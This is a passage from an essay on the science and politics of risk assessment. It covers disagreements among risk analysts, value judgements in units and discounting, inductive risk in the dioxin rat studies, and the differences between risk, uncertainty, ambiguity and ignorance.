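If differences in framing cause much of the disagreement, estimates should move closer together when all the teams assess the same system. European researchers set up benchmark exercises that can test this. One early exercise, listed in CORDIS, the EU's research project database, used an ammonia store to study the sources and size of uncertainties. Another CORDIS entry describes a plan for one team to run both a quick and a detailed analysis with a software package, and for a Dutch ministry to run the quick one independently.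 This would help separate differences between teams from differences between methods.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on a later exercise, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams assessed an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser plant. They received the same documents, could visit the site and agreed on some common assumptions. Each team first made its own list of possible accidents. The lists differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important accidents.

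The teams then assessed the same 11 accidents, and six teams estimated how often each would happen. For the accident on which they agreed most closely, the highest estimate was 12 times the lowest. The typical ratio was about 150, and for two accidents it was 20,000 or more. The estimates therefore varied widely even after the teams had agreed on the plant and the list of accidents. Comparing this exercise with the gas terminal assessments cannot show how much that agreement reduced the spread, because the terminals were a different technology with different assessors.

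One of the two widest gaps was for the rupture of a ten-inch pipe. The teams used similar failure rates, around one or two breaks per 10 million metres of pipe a year. But one assumed that the relevant section was 10 metres long and others that it was 900 metres. Some assumed that the pipe was in use all year, and another that it was in use for 20 hours a year. With a rate of one in 10 million, the frequencies for two combinations of these assumptions are:

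- 100 metres, 20 hours a year: 100 × 0.0000001 × 20/8,760 = about 0.00000002 breaks a year
- 900 metres, all year: 900 × 0.0000001 = 0.00009 breaks a year

The second figure is nearly 4,000 times the first. Two teams also differed on the large refrigerated tank. They took their failure rates from the same source, but one classed the tank as having a protective outer shell and the other as having full containment. The first team's estimate was 50 times the second's.

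These results support Wynne's claim that technical estimates contain unnoticed decisions about what the system is. The teams had agreed to assess the same pipe but meant different lengths of it. But the results weaken the claim that more information cannot settle such differences, because the plant's staff could have told the teams how long the pipe was and how often they used it. Some disagreements about the system are easy to resolve once somebody notices them, and the benchmark was a good way to notice them.

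The risk analysts can also point to Lauridsen and colleagues' finding that the six teams largely agreed on which accidents were most likely, and that all six ranked the complete rupture of a road tanker as the least likely. But this agreement depended partly on a shared method. The seventh team instead counted how many independent failures each accident would require, without estimating how likely those failures were, and it put the tanker rupture among the most likely accidents.

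Someone who read only one assessment would have had little warning that the teams' results differed. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier benchmark in which each team's reported error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' results. An analyst's error range usually covers uncertainty about the numbers in the analyst's own model, but not the possibility that another competent team would build a different model.

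The ammonia exercise also left out detailed study of human and managerial factors, and everyone took part as a professional risk analyst. It therefore could not test Wynne's broader cases, in which people disagreed about how workers, companies and governments would behave.

### Predicting how people will behave

A British committee relied on laboratory studies when it declared the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe if properly used. Wynne reports that some drums were missing labels, and that farm workers often had defective protective equipment or none and could not always refuse to spray in unsuitable weather. Workers were also reluctant to admit they were worried.

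Suppose a worker takes in one unit of a chemical on a day with good equipment and 50 units on a day when the equipment is missing or broken. If it is missing or broken one day in five, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 units a day. If the committee considered only days with good equipment, it could be right about the effects of one unit and still badly underestimate the danger to farm workers.

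Wynne argues that the workers, not the committee's scientists, were the experts on this subject. That is persuasive for working conditions, which the workers saw every day, but less so for whether 2,4,5-T had caused the illnesses in the union's dossier, since Wynne accepts that the evidence there was circumstantial. The committee needed both kinds of knowledge, and a survey of how farms actually used the weedkiller could have provided some of what it lacked.

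Scientists disagreed in a similar way about a proposed gas pipeline through Canada's Mackenzie Valley. Some assumed that the builders would follow the rules and work only in winter, when the frozen tundra could bear their machines. Others expected deadlines and the huge investment to push the work into summer, when it would do far more damage. They also disagreed about whether to assess the pipeline alone or include the roads, airfields and further pipelines that might follow it.

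The two sides at the 1977 Windscale inquiry had the same kind of disagreement over the proposed reprocessing plant. Officials and the nuclear industry treated it as a single plant because they expected to have a say in any later decision about more reactors. The objectors treated it as part of a future in which Britain traded plutonium and built many fast breeder reactors, which can run on it. Governments had excluded them before, so they thought this was their only chance to oppose that future. The chairman dismissed their wider definition as emotive. Wynne considers both definitions equally defensible, given each side's experience.

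This seems right about people's reasons in 1977, but both sides also made predictions that could prove true or false. Britain built the plant but abandoned its fast breeder programme in the 1990s, so the objectors were wrong about part of what they feared. The Mackenzie Valley dispute also involved predictions, and evidence from earlier Arctic projects might have shown how often builders kept to the winter season. Type 2 disagreements often contain factual questions about institutions. Engineers may not think to study these questions, and the answers may come too late for the decision.

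Residents near Windscale, which the industry renamed Sellafield, raised another question that officials had not asked. *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?* (Wynne, 2004) recounts that in the 1970s local people noticed what seemed to be too many cases of childhood leukaemia. The plant's operator and the health authorities rejected the idea, and the authorities refused to give an investigator their data. After a television documentary in 1983, an official inquiry confirmed the excess from health statistics but could not establish its cause. People then commonly credited the inquiry with discovering the excess, although residents had noticed it years earlier.

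The essay's title, "May the sheep safely graze?", refers to Wynne's best-known case. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, the English county where Sellafield stands. The government banned farmers in the worst-affected areas from moving or slaughtering their sheep. It expected the ban to last about three weeks, because its scientists thought the soil would soon bind the caesium and keep it out of the grass. Clay soil does this, but the hills are acidic peat, and the grass there kept taking up caesium. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

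The scientists also misjudged how hill farms work. To test whether a clay mineral would keep caesium out of the grass, they fenced sheep into treated and untreated plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition in fenced plots, and the scientists eventually gave up the trial. Officials had treated the farms as much alike and easy to control, though the farmers knew how much the farms varied. Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium had come from Sellafield, which had a serious fire in 1957. They lost confidence in scientists who had sounded so certain about Chernobyl.

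The Cumbrian case shows that local knowledge can expose a false assumption in an expert's model, but not that the scientists' and farmers' accounts of the soil were equally valid. The scientists had applied a result from one soil to another, and further measurements corrected the mistake. Measuring caesium was less useful for correcting their account of the farms, because they needed information about sheep and farmers.

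Wynne also warns against treating the lack of open protest as trust. In discussing the early decades of nuclear power, he argues that people who depend on an institution may keep quiet because they see no alternative. An assessor who hears no objections to a definition of the system therefore cannot assume that everyone accepts it.

### Questions outside the risk assessment

In later essays, Wynne went beyond the question of where to draw the system's boundary and argued that officials who ask only whether a technology is safe treat its purpose as settled. During the disputes over genetically modified crops around 2000, many people wanted to know who needed the crops, who would profit and who would take responsibility if something unexpected happened. Officials tended to hear these questions as mistaken beliefs about risk and answer them with more evidence on safety.

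The gas terminals fit this argument well. Companies and governments had to decide whether to import gas, how much to import, where to put a terminal and how to design it. Mandl and Lathrop found that risk assessors generally became involved only in the last two decisions, and considered only deaths from accidents at the terminal. Californian companies had justified their plans mainly by the danger of a gas shortage, but the assessors did not compare this risk with the risk of an accident. Assessors who began work after a company had chosen its site could recommend safer equipment but were very unlikely to conclude that nobody should build there.

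The companies withdrew their Californian plans after about 15 years of investigations and negotiations, according to Kunreuther and colleagues. The companies said the state no longer needed the gas. Better estimates of how far a gas cloud drifts would not have helped anyone foresee this.

Risk analysts have a practical reason to keep the question narrow. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that a fully comprehensive analysis might take decades, while a team can finish a study of accidents at one site. A narrow assessment is also useful if other people examine the need for the project and the alternatives to it. It becomes a problem when nobody examines them, or when a finding of low risk replaces a decision on whether the project is worthwhile.

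Not all risk analysts defend the narrow question. Kaplan and Garrick had already written that nobody can judge a risk acceptable without looking at the benefits and the alternatives. Mandl and Lathrop wanted assessors to compare the risks and benefits of every option, including building no terminal. That comparison would address much of Wynne's complaint, although someone would still have to decide which options to compare and whose benefits to count.

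## Value judgements inside the calculation

Analysts who agree on where a system begins and ends still have to decide which harms to count, how to add them up and what to assume where evidence is missing. These choices depend partly on what people care about, so a site visit can't settle them the way it could have settled the length of the ammonia pipe. Changing them can reverse a result even when every measurement stays the same.

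### The unit of risk

Imagine a mining industry that replaces many of its workers with machines. The figures are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 100 | 80 | Down 20% |
| Output (million tonnes) | 100 | 160 | Up 60% |
| Workers | 100,000 | 40,000 | Down 60% |
| Deaths per million tonnes | 1 | 0.5 | Halved |
| Deaths per 1,000 workers | 1 | 2 | Doubled |

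The mine owners can truthfully report that deaths per tonne have halved, and the union that each miner is now twice as likely to die in a given year. A health minister may care more about the fall in total deaths. Wynne makes the same point about industrial plants, where workers may want to know the risk per hour of work, managers the risk per unit of output, and residents the risk for the time they live nearby.

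The right unit depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two fuels should compare deaths per unit of energy, but someone considering mining work needs the risk per worker. An analyst can also report all the figures side by side with very little effort, but this is less likely when a method has already fixed the unit. Cox's formula for comparing energy sources counts deaths per unit of product, so an analyst using it would record the changes in this industry as an improvement and might never calculate the risk to each miner.

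### Which harms count

The mining table leaves out injuries and lung disease that kills miners after they retire. To include them, the analyst needs a common scale. Regulators often use money, though some harms, such as violations of rights, are hard to express in money. For deaths, US agencies use the "value per statistical life". According to the Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution*, this value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut that risk by one in 100,000, the value is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death.

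People with less money would usually pay less. An agency that valued each group by its own willingness to pay would therefore count a poor person's death for less than a rich person's. Using one average for everybody avoids this but is also a value judgement.

In a January 2026 rule on emissions from gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that lower levels of ozone and fine particles (PM2.5) prevent. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency said its old approach had conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified. Newsday reports that under President Biden, the EPA had estimated that a rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. The agency now criticizes its past practice of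 giving such figures without ranges.

STS scholars have often made the same complaint about false precision, but the remedy for an estimate without a range is to publish one. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reports that the EPA still estimated the turbine rule's costs to industry, at roughly $22.6 million a year. The dollar total therefore includes costs but no health benefits, which has the same effect as valuing those benefits at zero.

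Leaving out a money value can be legitimate. Jeff Holmstead, an EPA official in the Bush administration, told GBH (2026) that the agency had done so in some rules on hazardous pollutants whose effects are less certain. But he added that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to put a money value on both costs and benefits. Researchers outside the agency still put a money value on pollution. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that repealing US standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion of losses through air pollution.

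### What a total leaves out

Multiplying probability by consequence makes these three invented dangers look the same.

| Danger | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | People at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls among window cleaners | Near certain | 1 | 1 | 1,000 workers who know the danger and accept it for the pay |
| Explosion at a chemical plant | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 neighbours who opposed the plant |
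| A harmful additive in bread | Near certain | 1 | 1 | 10 million customers who have never heard of it |

The curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended would separate the plant from the other two, because only the plant can kill many people at once. A limit on individual risk would separate the bread from the other two, because each customer faces a risk of one in 10 million a year, while each cleaner or neighbour faces a risk of one in 1,000. Neither method records that the cleaners agreed to the danger and the neighbours did not.

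Some risk engineers want assessors to go further than such curves and limits. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, point out that the probability of each outcome does not determine which outcomes matter. The National Academies noted in 1989 that a single measure of risk can dissatisfy people who want to consider some deaths separately, for instance because they think certain victims deserve special protection.

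A good defence of the simple total is that it gives every death the same weight. Suppose a government will pay ten times as much to prevent a death among the plant's neighbours as to prevent one among the window cleaners. With the same money it might save one neighbour or ten cleaners. Some people would accept this because the neighbours did not choose the risk, and others would find it indefensible. An analyst who reports only the total has sided with the second group, perhaps without meaning to, even though the arithmetic is correct.

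Analysts also have to decide how much a future death counts. They commonly discount future costs and benefits, and if they treat deaths in the same way, N deaths in t years count today as

N / (1 + r)ᵗ

where r is the yearly discount rate. Suppose that buried waste will kill 100 people in 50 years unless a company moves it, and that moving it will kill 10 workers now. At a rate of 3%, the 100 deaths count as about 23, so the company should move the waste. At 7% they count as about 3, so it should leave the waste where it is.

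Discounting money makes sense because money can earn interest. The case for discounting deaths is weaker, since a person who dies in 50 years loses as much as one who dies today. But an analyst who discounts money and not lives will often conclude that a government should postpone its safety spending, because the same sum plus interest will save more people later. Both positions are uncomfortable, and analysts cannot use accident statistics to choose between them.

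### How much evidence is enough

Values can also affect which factual claims an assessor accepts. Inductive risk is the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists must make ethical judgements to deal with this risk.

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
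3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.

In Rudner's example, a scientist should want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

Rudner argued that scientists use values when they decide whether to accept a result, which is part of the science itself. He thought earlier arguments for values in science were too weak because they relied on scientists' choice of what to study and their personal biases. A defender of value-free science can answer that choosing a topic comes before the science and that bias is a fault scientists should correct, but neither answer applies to the decision to accept a result.

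Statisticians make this decision when they choose a significance level. At the usual 5% level, a researcher who tests many harmless chemicals will wrongly find an effect in about one in 20. With a stricter level, the researcher would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful chemicals. Only a better experiment reduces both errors, and a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the 1990s.

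A simple rule makes the role of values explicit. Let p be the probability that a chemical is harmful, c1 the cost of restricting it if it is harmless (a false alarm), and c2 the cost of allowing it if it is harmful (a missed harm). Restricting the chemical has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c1, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × c2. A regulator who wants the lower expected cost should restrict the chemical when

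p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.3.

| Cost of false alarm : missed harm | Threshold | Expected cost of restricting | Expected cost of allowing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Allow |
| 1:9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Restrict |

Two regulators can agree completely about the evidence and still reach opposite decisions because they make different value judgements. An AI developer makes the same kind of judgement when deciding whether an ambiguous test result should trigger safeguards.

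### Leaving the decision to others

In this example, a scientist could supply the probability of 0.3 and leave the costs to the regulator. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, recommended this division of labour. He rejected Rudner's first step, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will give the wrong answer to either the vet or the doctor. If the scientist reports the probability, each can apply a suitable threshold.

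Rudner had already considered this reply. Rudner wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. Jeffrey called this a weighty objection, but answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. Jeffrey also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how much probability evidence confers on a hypothesis, and that the proposal looked little like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism as laws without saying how probable they are.

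Jeffrey's proposal works well for the vaccine, because a manufacturer can test many batches and check whether those it gave a 99% chance of being safe were safe 99 times in 100. The proposal is harder to apply when scientists make many small judgements before anyone calculates a probability.

### Counting tumours in rats

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found judgements of this kind in research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product that also contaminated the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had given rats dioxin for two years. Regulators in several countries used the results, and pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times. They counted these numbers of livers with tumours:

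| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg of body weight) | 1978, Dow's study | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The pathologists disagreed about which abnormal growths were tumours. The seven who made the 1990 reading used a newer classification that was supposed to make the distinction clearer, but they still disagreed and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their reading.

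A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some tumours, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling them all tumours will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for controls that protect nobody. Douglas argues that pathologists ought to weigh these consequences when a slide is unclear. Values only help a scientist decide which mistake to guard against more carefully. They are not evidence, since wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Douglas told MSUToday that scientists writing about dioxin often cited fears of too much or too little regulation to justify their technical choices.

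Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally reduce the problem, because a tendency to call doubtful growths tumours would then affect treated and untreated rats alike. It could not work fully here because dioxin had visibly damaged livers at the two higher doses. The pathologists could recognise livers from those groups, which had most of the doubtful growths.

The readings agree more than the raw counts suggest. In all three, rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than untreated rats, and rats on the lowest dose did not. The readings differ on how strong the effect is, and here the choice of measure matters again. At the middle dose, subtracting the tumour rate among untreated rats leaves an excess of about 30 percentage points in 1978, 35 in 1980 and 16 in 1990. Dividing the middle-dose rate by the untreated rate instead gives ratios of 3.8, 2.9 and 7.7. The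 paper industry's 1990 reading therefore makes dioxin look least dangerous by subtraction and most dangerous by division, although the high ratio depends on only two tumours among the untreated rats.

A follower of Jeffrey could ask pathologists to give the probability that each slide shows a tumour. Suppose a group has 9 clear tumours and 18 doubtful growths, each 50% likely to be a tumour. The pathologists would report an expected total of 9 + 18 × 0.5 = 18, and regulators could see how much doubt lay behind it. The 50% would still be a judgement, but one about likelihood, not about which mistake is worse. So the dioxin case does not prove that scientists must use values in reading slides, but it does show how a simple count can hide judgements that affect regulation, because anyone who sees only the total cannot tell which cases were doubtful.

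### Defaults for low doses

Even if everyone had agreed on the slides, it would still have been unclear whether very small doses of dioxin cause cancer. Regulators handle this uncertainty with a default assumption, usually either that doses below some threshold are safe or that risk falls in proportion to dose.

Toxicologists have good reasons to assume that some substances have a safe dose and that others carry some risk at any dose. Most poisons are harmless in small enough amounts. But radiation can start a cancer by damaging a single cell, and US agencies assume that chemicals that damage DNA work in roughly the same way. Dioxin fits neither pattern neatly, because it seems to help existing cancer cells grow without damaging DNA.

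Supporters of a threshold pointed to the damaged livers. In the 1990 reading, eight of the nine livers with tumours at the middle dose were also damaged, as were all 18 at the highest dose. If the damage caused the tumours, a dose too small to damage the liver would be safe. Critics replied that the damage might only have accompanied the tumours, and that the study was too small to find a threshold. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, a group of 50 would have, on average, half an extra case. If people reacted the same way, a population of 10 million would have 100,000 extra cases.

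Douglas reports that countries that assumed dioxin does not cause cancer below a threshold dose allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries that did not, such as the US. Regulators who present either assumption as a purely scientific finding have not explained why they would rather risk needless costs than extra cancers, or the reverse.

### Hedging instead of choosing

The value-free ideal is the principle that scientists should not rely on moral or political values to justify their findings. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) supports it on the grounds that institutions with a democratic mandate, not a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. Betz accepts that scientists who give a plain answer under uncertainty have to decide which errors to risk, but denies that scientists have to give a plain answer.

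Scientists can hedge, for example by giving ranges or stating what follows from each assumption. For dioxin, they could report that between 9 and 27 of the 50 rats on the middle dose had tumours. They could also state which limit follows from assuming a threshold and which from assuming a straight line, so that regulators would see the hundredfold difference and choose between them. Betz takes as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. It distinguishes six levels of knowledge, and authors give a full probability distribution only at the highest. At the lowest, they may simply report that scientists understand the process poorly.

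Douglas objected in 2009 that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so a scientist still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the fact that coal burns. The claim "Nobody knows whether dioxin has a threshold" probably meets that standard.

It also gives a regulator very little help. A narrower claim would be more useful, but scientists would have to decide which models are plausible enough to include, and they could be wrong. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, adds that advisers have to put their results into a form policymakers can use. On the IPCC's scale, for instance, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. An author who thinks the probability is between 60% and 70% has to decide whether to use the word, and may reasonably consider what readers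 will do if it is wrong.

Betz treats the value-free ideal as a goal to approach and grants that scientists may lack the time or money to vary every assumption. Some critics fear that heavily qualified advice leads to worse decisions, but Betz notes that they offer little evidence for this. In *Individual values and inductive risk*, Hatchwell writes that the argument from inductive risk has nevertheless become widely accepted, but defends Jeffrey's reply to it.

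The two sides agree on some practical advice, since Betz points out that Douglas also favours stating results as conditional on value assumptions. They differ mainly over the judgements that remain. Betz wants scientists to keep removing them, while Douglas thinks scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes and should weigh them. Betz has the stronger case when a scientist could show officials the alternatives but quietly picks one, because voters never chose that scientist's view of how much a false alarm matters. Douglas's position is more convincing for the many small laboratory decisions that nobody has the money to repeat in every possible way.

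### Choices that users do not see

Declaring a choice is most useful when readers can change it and repeat the calculation. Anyone with the mining figures can divide by workers instead of tonnes. Readers can just as easily replace a discount rate of 7% with 3%, or a threshold model with a linear one, and see how much the answer changes. Those who still disagree will then know what they disagree about.

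Some choices are harder to notice because they come with the method. Researchers usually take their significance level from the custom of their field or from a statistics program, as Douglas observes, so a toxicologist may never think of 5% as a decision about how many harmful chemicals to miss. The dose spacing and sample size of an experiment are also choices. Toxicologists usually set doses ten times apart, and if they miss an effect at one dose, the "safe" dose they report will be at least ten times too high. A study of 50 rats is too small to reveal a 1% effect, however researchers analyse the data.

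The layout of a spreadsheet can have a similar effect. If its only columns are for probability and deaths, an analyst has nowhere to record whether the neighbours agreed to the plant. Analysts often test a result by varying the numbers, but this does not reveal that a column is missing.

Rudner warned that scientists who make value decisions by habit leave part of their method "scientifically out of control", and he wanted them to be precise about the judgements they make. But scientists can be precise only about judgements they have noticed. Regulators learned how much depended on how pathologists read the rat livers because someone had kept the slides, and the EPA and the paper industry asked pathologists to re-examine them.

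## Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

A regulator who compares the expected costs of restricting and allowing a chemical needs a probability of harm. For road accidents, analysts can estimate this from decades of records. For a new technology, they may have no sound basis for an estimate, or may not know what harm to look for. STS scholars argue that assessors too often report a probability even then.

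### Knight's distinction

The strict meaning of "uncertainty" goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain why some businesses make a profit. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which people do not know the distribution, usually because the case is too unusual to belong to such a group.

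A glassworks that always loses 2% of its bottles to breakage faces a risk in Knight's sense. It can add the loss to its prices, and so can its competitors. Knight argued that a measurable loss is therefore just another cost, and that profit comes from ventures such as launching an unfamiliar product, where owners have to rely on their own judgement of the odds.

Faber, Manstetten and Proops (1992), in *Humankind and the Environment*, add ignorance to Knight's risk and uncertainty and illustrate all three with a day at the races. A racegoer studies the horses' form and gives each one a probability of winning, which is risk. The racegoer also knows that bad weather might stop the racing but has no probability for it, which is uncertainty. On arrival, the racegoer finds that a developer has turned the racecourse into a shopping mall. The racegoer had not considered that possibility, which is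 ignorance.

Knight would probably have classed the horse race as uncertainty rather than risk, because he required a known distribution for risk, and the racegoer's odds are an opinion about a single race. Much of the later argument about risk assessment is over whether such an opinion is good enough.

### Wynne's list and Stirling's grid

Wynne (1992), in *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, distinguished four conditions. Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, restates them along these lines:

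- **Risk:** assessors know the possible effects and their probabilities.
- **Uncertainty:** they know the possible effects but not the probabilities.
- **Ignorance:** they do not know some of the important effects, so they cannot ask the right questions.
- **Indeterminacy:** the causal chain is itself open, because events outrun people's control and because findings from limited conditions may not hold elsewhere.

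Britain's experience with mad cow disease (BSE) illustrates indeterminacy. In 1989 the government banned cattle brain, spinal cord and some other organs from human food. How well the ban protected people depended on how carefully slaughterhouse workers removed the organs and how carefully inspectors checked. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to some carcasses.

Stirling arranges risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance in a grid. In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, he points out that a risk calculation needs knowledge of both probabilities and possibilities, and that either can be missing.

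| | Assessors can define the outcomes | Assessors cannot define the outcomes, or disagree about them |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound basis for probabilities** | Risk: road deaths next year | Ambiguity: the effect of genetically modified (GM) crops on farmland weeds |
| **No sound basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty: a large release of radioactivity from a reactor | Ignorance: the effect of refrigerator gases on the ozone layer, as of 1950 |

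Ordinary risk methods suit road deaths because there are many deaths to count and conditions change slowly. Stirling accepts these methods for transport safety statistics, familiar diseases and consumer products in normal use, but warns that surprises can occur even there.

Stirling contrasts models that put the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million per reactor per year with a historical record worse than one in 4,000. That record includes one reactor at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The same tsunami caused all three Fukushima failures, so it may be fairer to count two events, or about one per 8,000 reactor-years. Even so, if the true average had been one in a million, the chance of two or more separate events in that time would have been about 0.01%.

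A nuclear engineer could answer that the calculations were for particular designs, and that Chernobyl's Soviet design lacked the strong containment building common elsewhere. This is a reasonable defence of the calculations for other reactors. But if each design is judged separately, it has far fewer years of operation behind it, and so less evidence that its calculated figure is right.

Ambiguity arises when people agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it is a harm. In British field trials published in 2003, for example, fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds than conventional fields. Farmers want fewer weeds, but conservationists worried about birds that eat weed seeds.

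Stirling adds that regulators may be answering different questions, such as whether a crop is safe, whether it is the safest option, or whether it is worse than what farmers grow now. People can also rank the options in ways that do not combine. Suppose three groups of equal size have these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | GM | Conventional | Organic |
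| Group 2 | Conventional | Organic | GM |
| Group 3 | Organic | GM | Conventional |

Two out of three groups prefer GM to conventional crops, two prefer conventional to organic, and two prefer organic to GM. Whatever the government picks, a majority would prefer something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always avoid problems of this kind while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. Stirling draws on this result to call definitive science-based decisions under ambiguity a "contradiction in terms". That is too strong, because the problem does not arise with every set of preferences. If all three groups ranked organic crops last, the government could safely rule out organic crops.

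Stirling's grid has no cell for what Wynne calls indeterminacy. The grid's categories describe what people know, so the slaughterhouse problem would count as uncertainty about how often workers leave spinal cord behind, which a survey could reduce. Indeterminacy is a property of the process itself. Workers might become more careful after a survey, or less careful once officials have declared beef safe, so last year's figures may not hold next year. A government can therefore respond to indeterminacy by continuing to inspect slaughterhouses as well as by measuring more accurately.

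Wynne's 1992 list did not include ambiguity as a category. Wynne later added it and credited Stirling with improving the scheme. Neither scheme removes the need for judgement, since people can also disagree about which category a case belongs to. The nuclear engineer, for example, might well put reactors under risk.

### Sixty-three studies of energy

In a 2010 article in *Nature*, Stirling compared 63 studies that estimated the monetary cost of the damage energy technologies do to health and the environment. Many gave a very narrow uncertainty range or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. Stirling concluded that the overlapping ranges could support almost any ranking of the technologies, and therefore almost any energy policy.

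The differences show that the narrow ranges in individual studies were misleading, but the conclusion about rankings needs more support. An invented example with two studies shows why. One values a life at €1 million and the other at €10 million, and the costs are in cents per unit of electricity.

| | Coal | Gas | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life valued at €1 million | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Life valued at €10 million | 40 | 20 | 5 |
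| Range across both studies | 4–40 | 2–20 | 0.5–5 |

Both studies rank coal worst and wind best, although the ranges overlap, so comparing wind's highest figure with coal's lowest would make wind look more damaging. The overlap shows only that it is unsafe to compare a figure from one study with a figure from another. To show that the ranking is open, a critic needs studies that rank the technologies differently. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences, as it did with the gas terminals, because a coal plant near a city harms more people than one in a desert.

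Stirling's practical advice holds despite this objection. An official who sees only one of the 63 studies will be too confident, so Stirling wants advisers to present several reasonable interpretations and state the assumptions behind each. The Bank of England already does something like this when it publishes the differing views of the committee members who set interest rates.

### Failures too rare to test

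Some probabilities are unknown only because nobody has done the experiment. For very rare failures, nobody could finish it.

Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After a test with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that would have given such a good result only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T, or about 3 / T

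A thousand hours without failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three per thousand hours. Aviation regulators want safety-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Confirming that with the same confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single unit.

| Units tested at once | Years of testing without a failure |
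|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 |
| 10 | 34,200 |
| 1,000 | 342 |
| 10,000 | 34 |

One failure during the test would raise the required test time to about 4.7 billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, states that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies to be tested at once. The calculation also assumes that the test reproduces the conditions of real use.

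Repairing software faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

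Engineers usually get around the limits of testing by installing back-ups and multiplying the failure probabilities, as in a fault tree. For software, they can ask separate teams to write programs for the same task. But these programs still tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team. The engineers then have to estimate how often they fail together, which for very rare failures requires another impossibly long test.

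Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers then have to worry more about whether they can trust the simulation and the program that checks its answers.

### Trans-science

The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg described this problem in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He called questions of fact "trans-scientific" if scientists can state them in scientific terms but cannot answer them.

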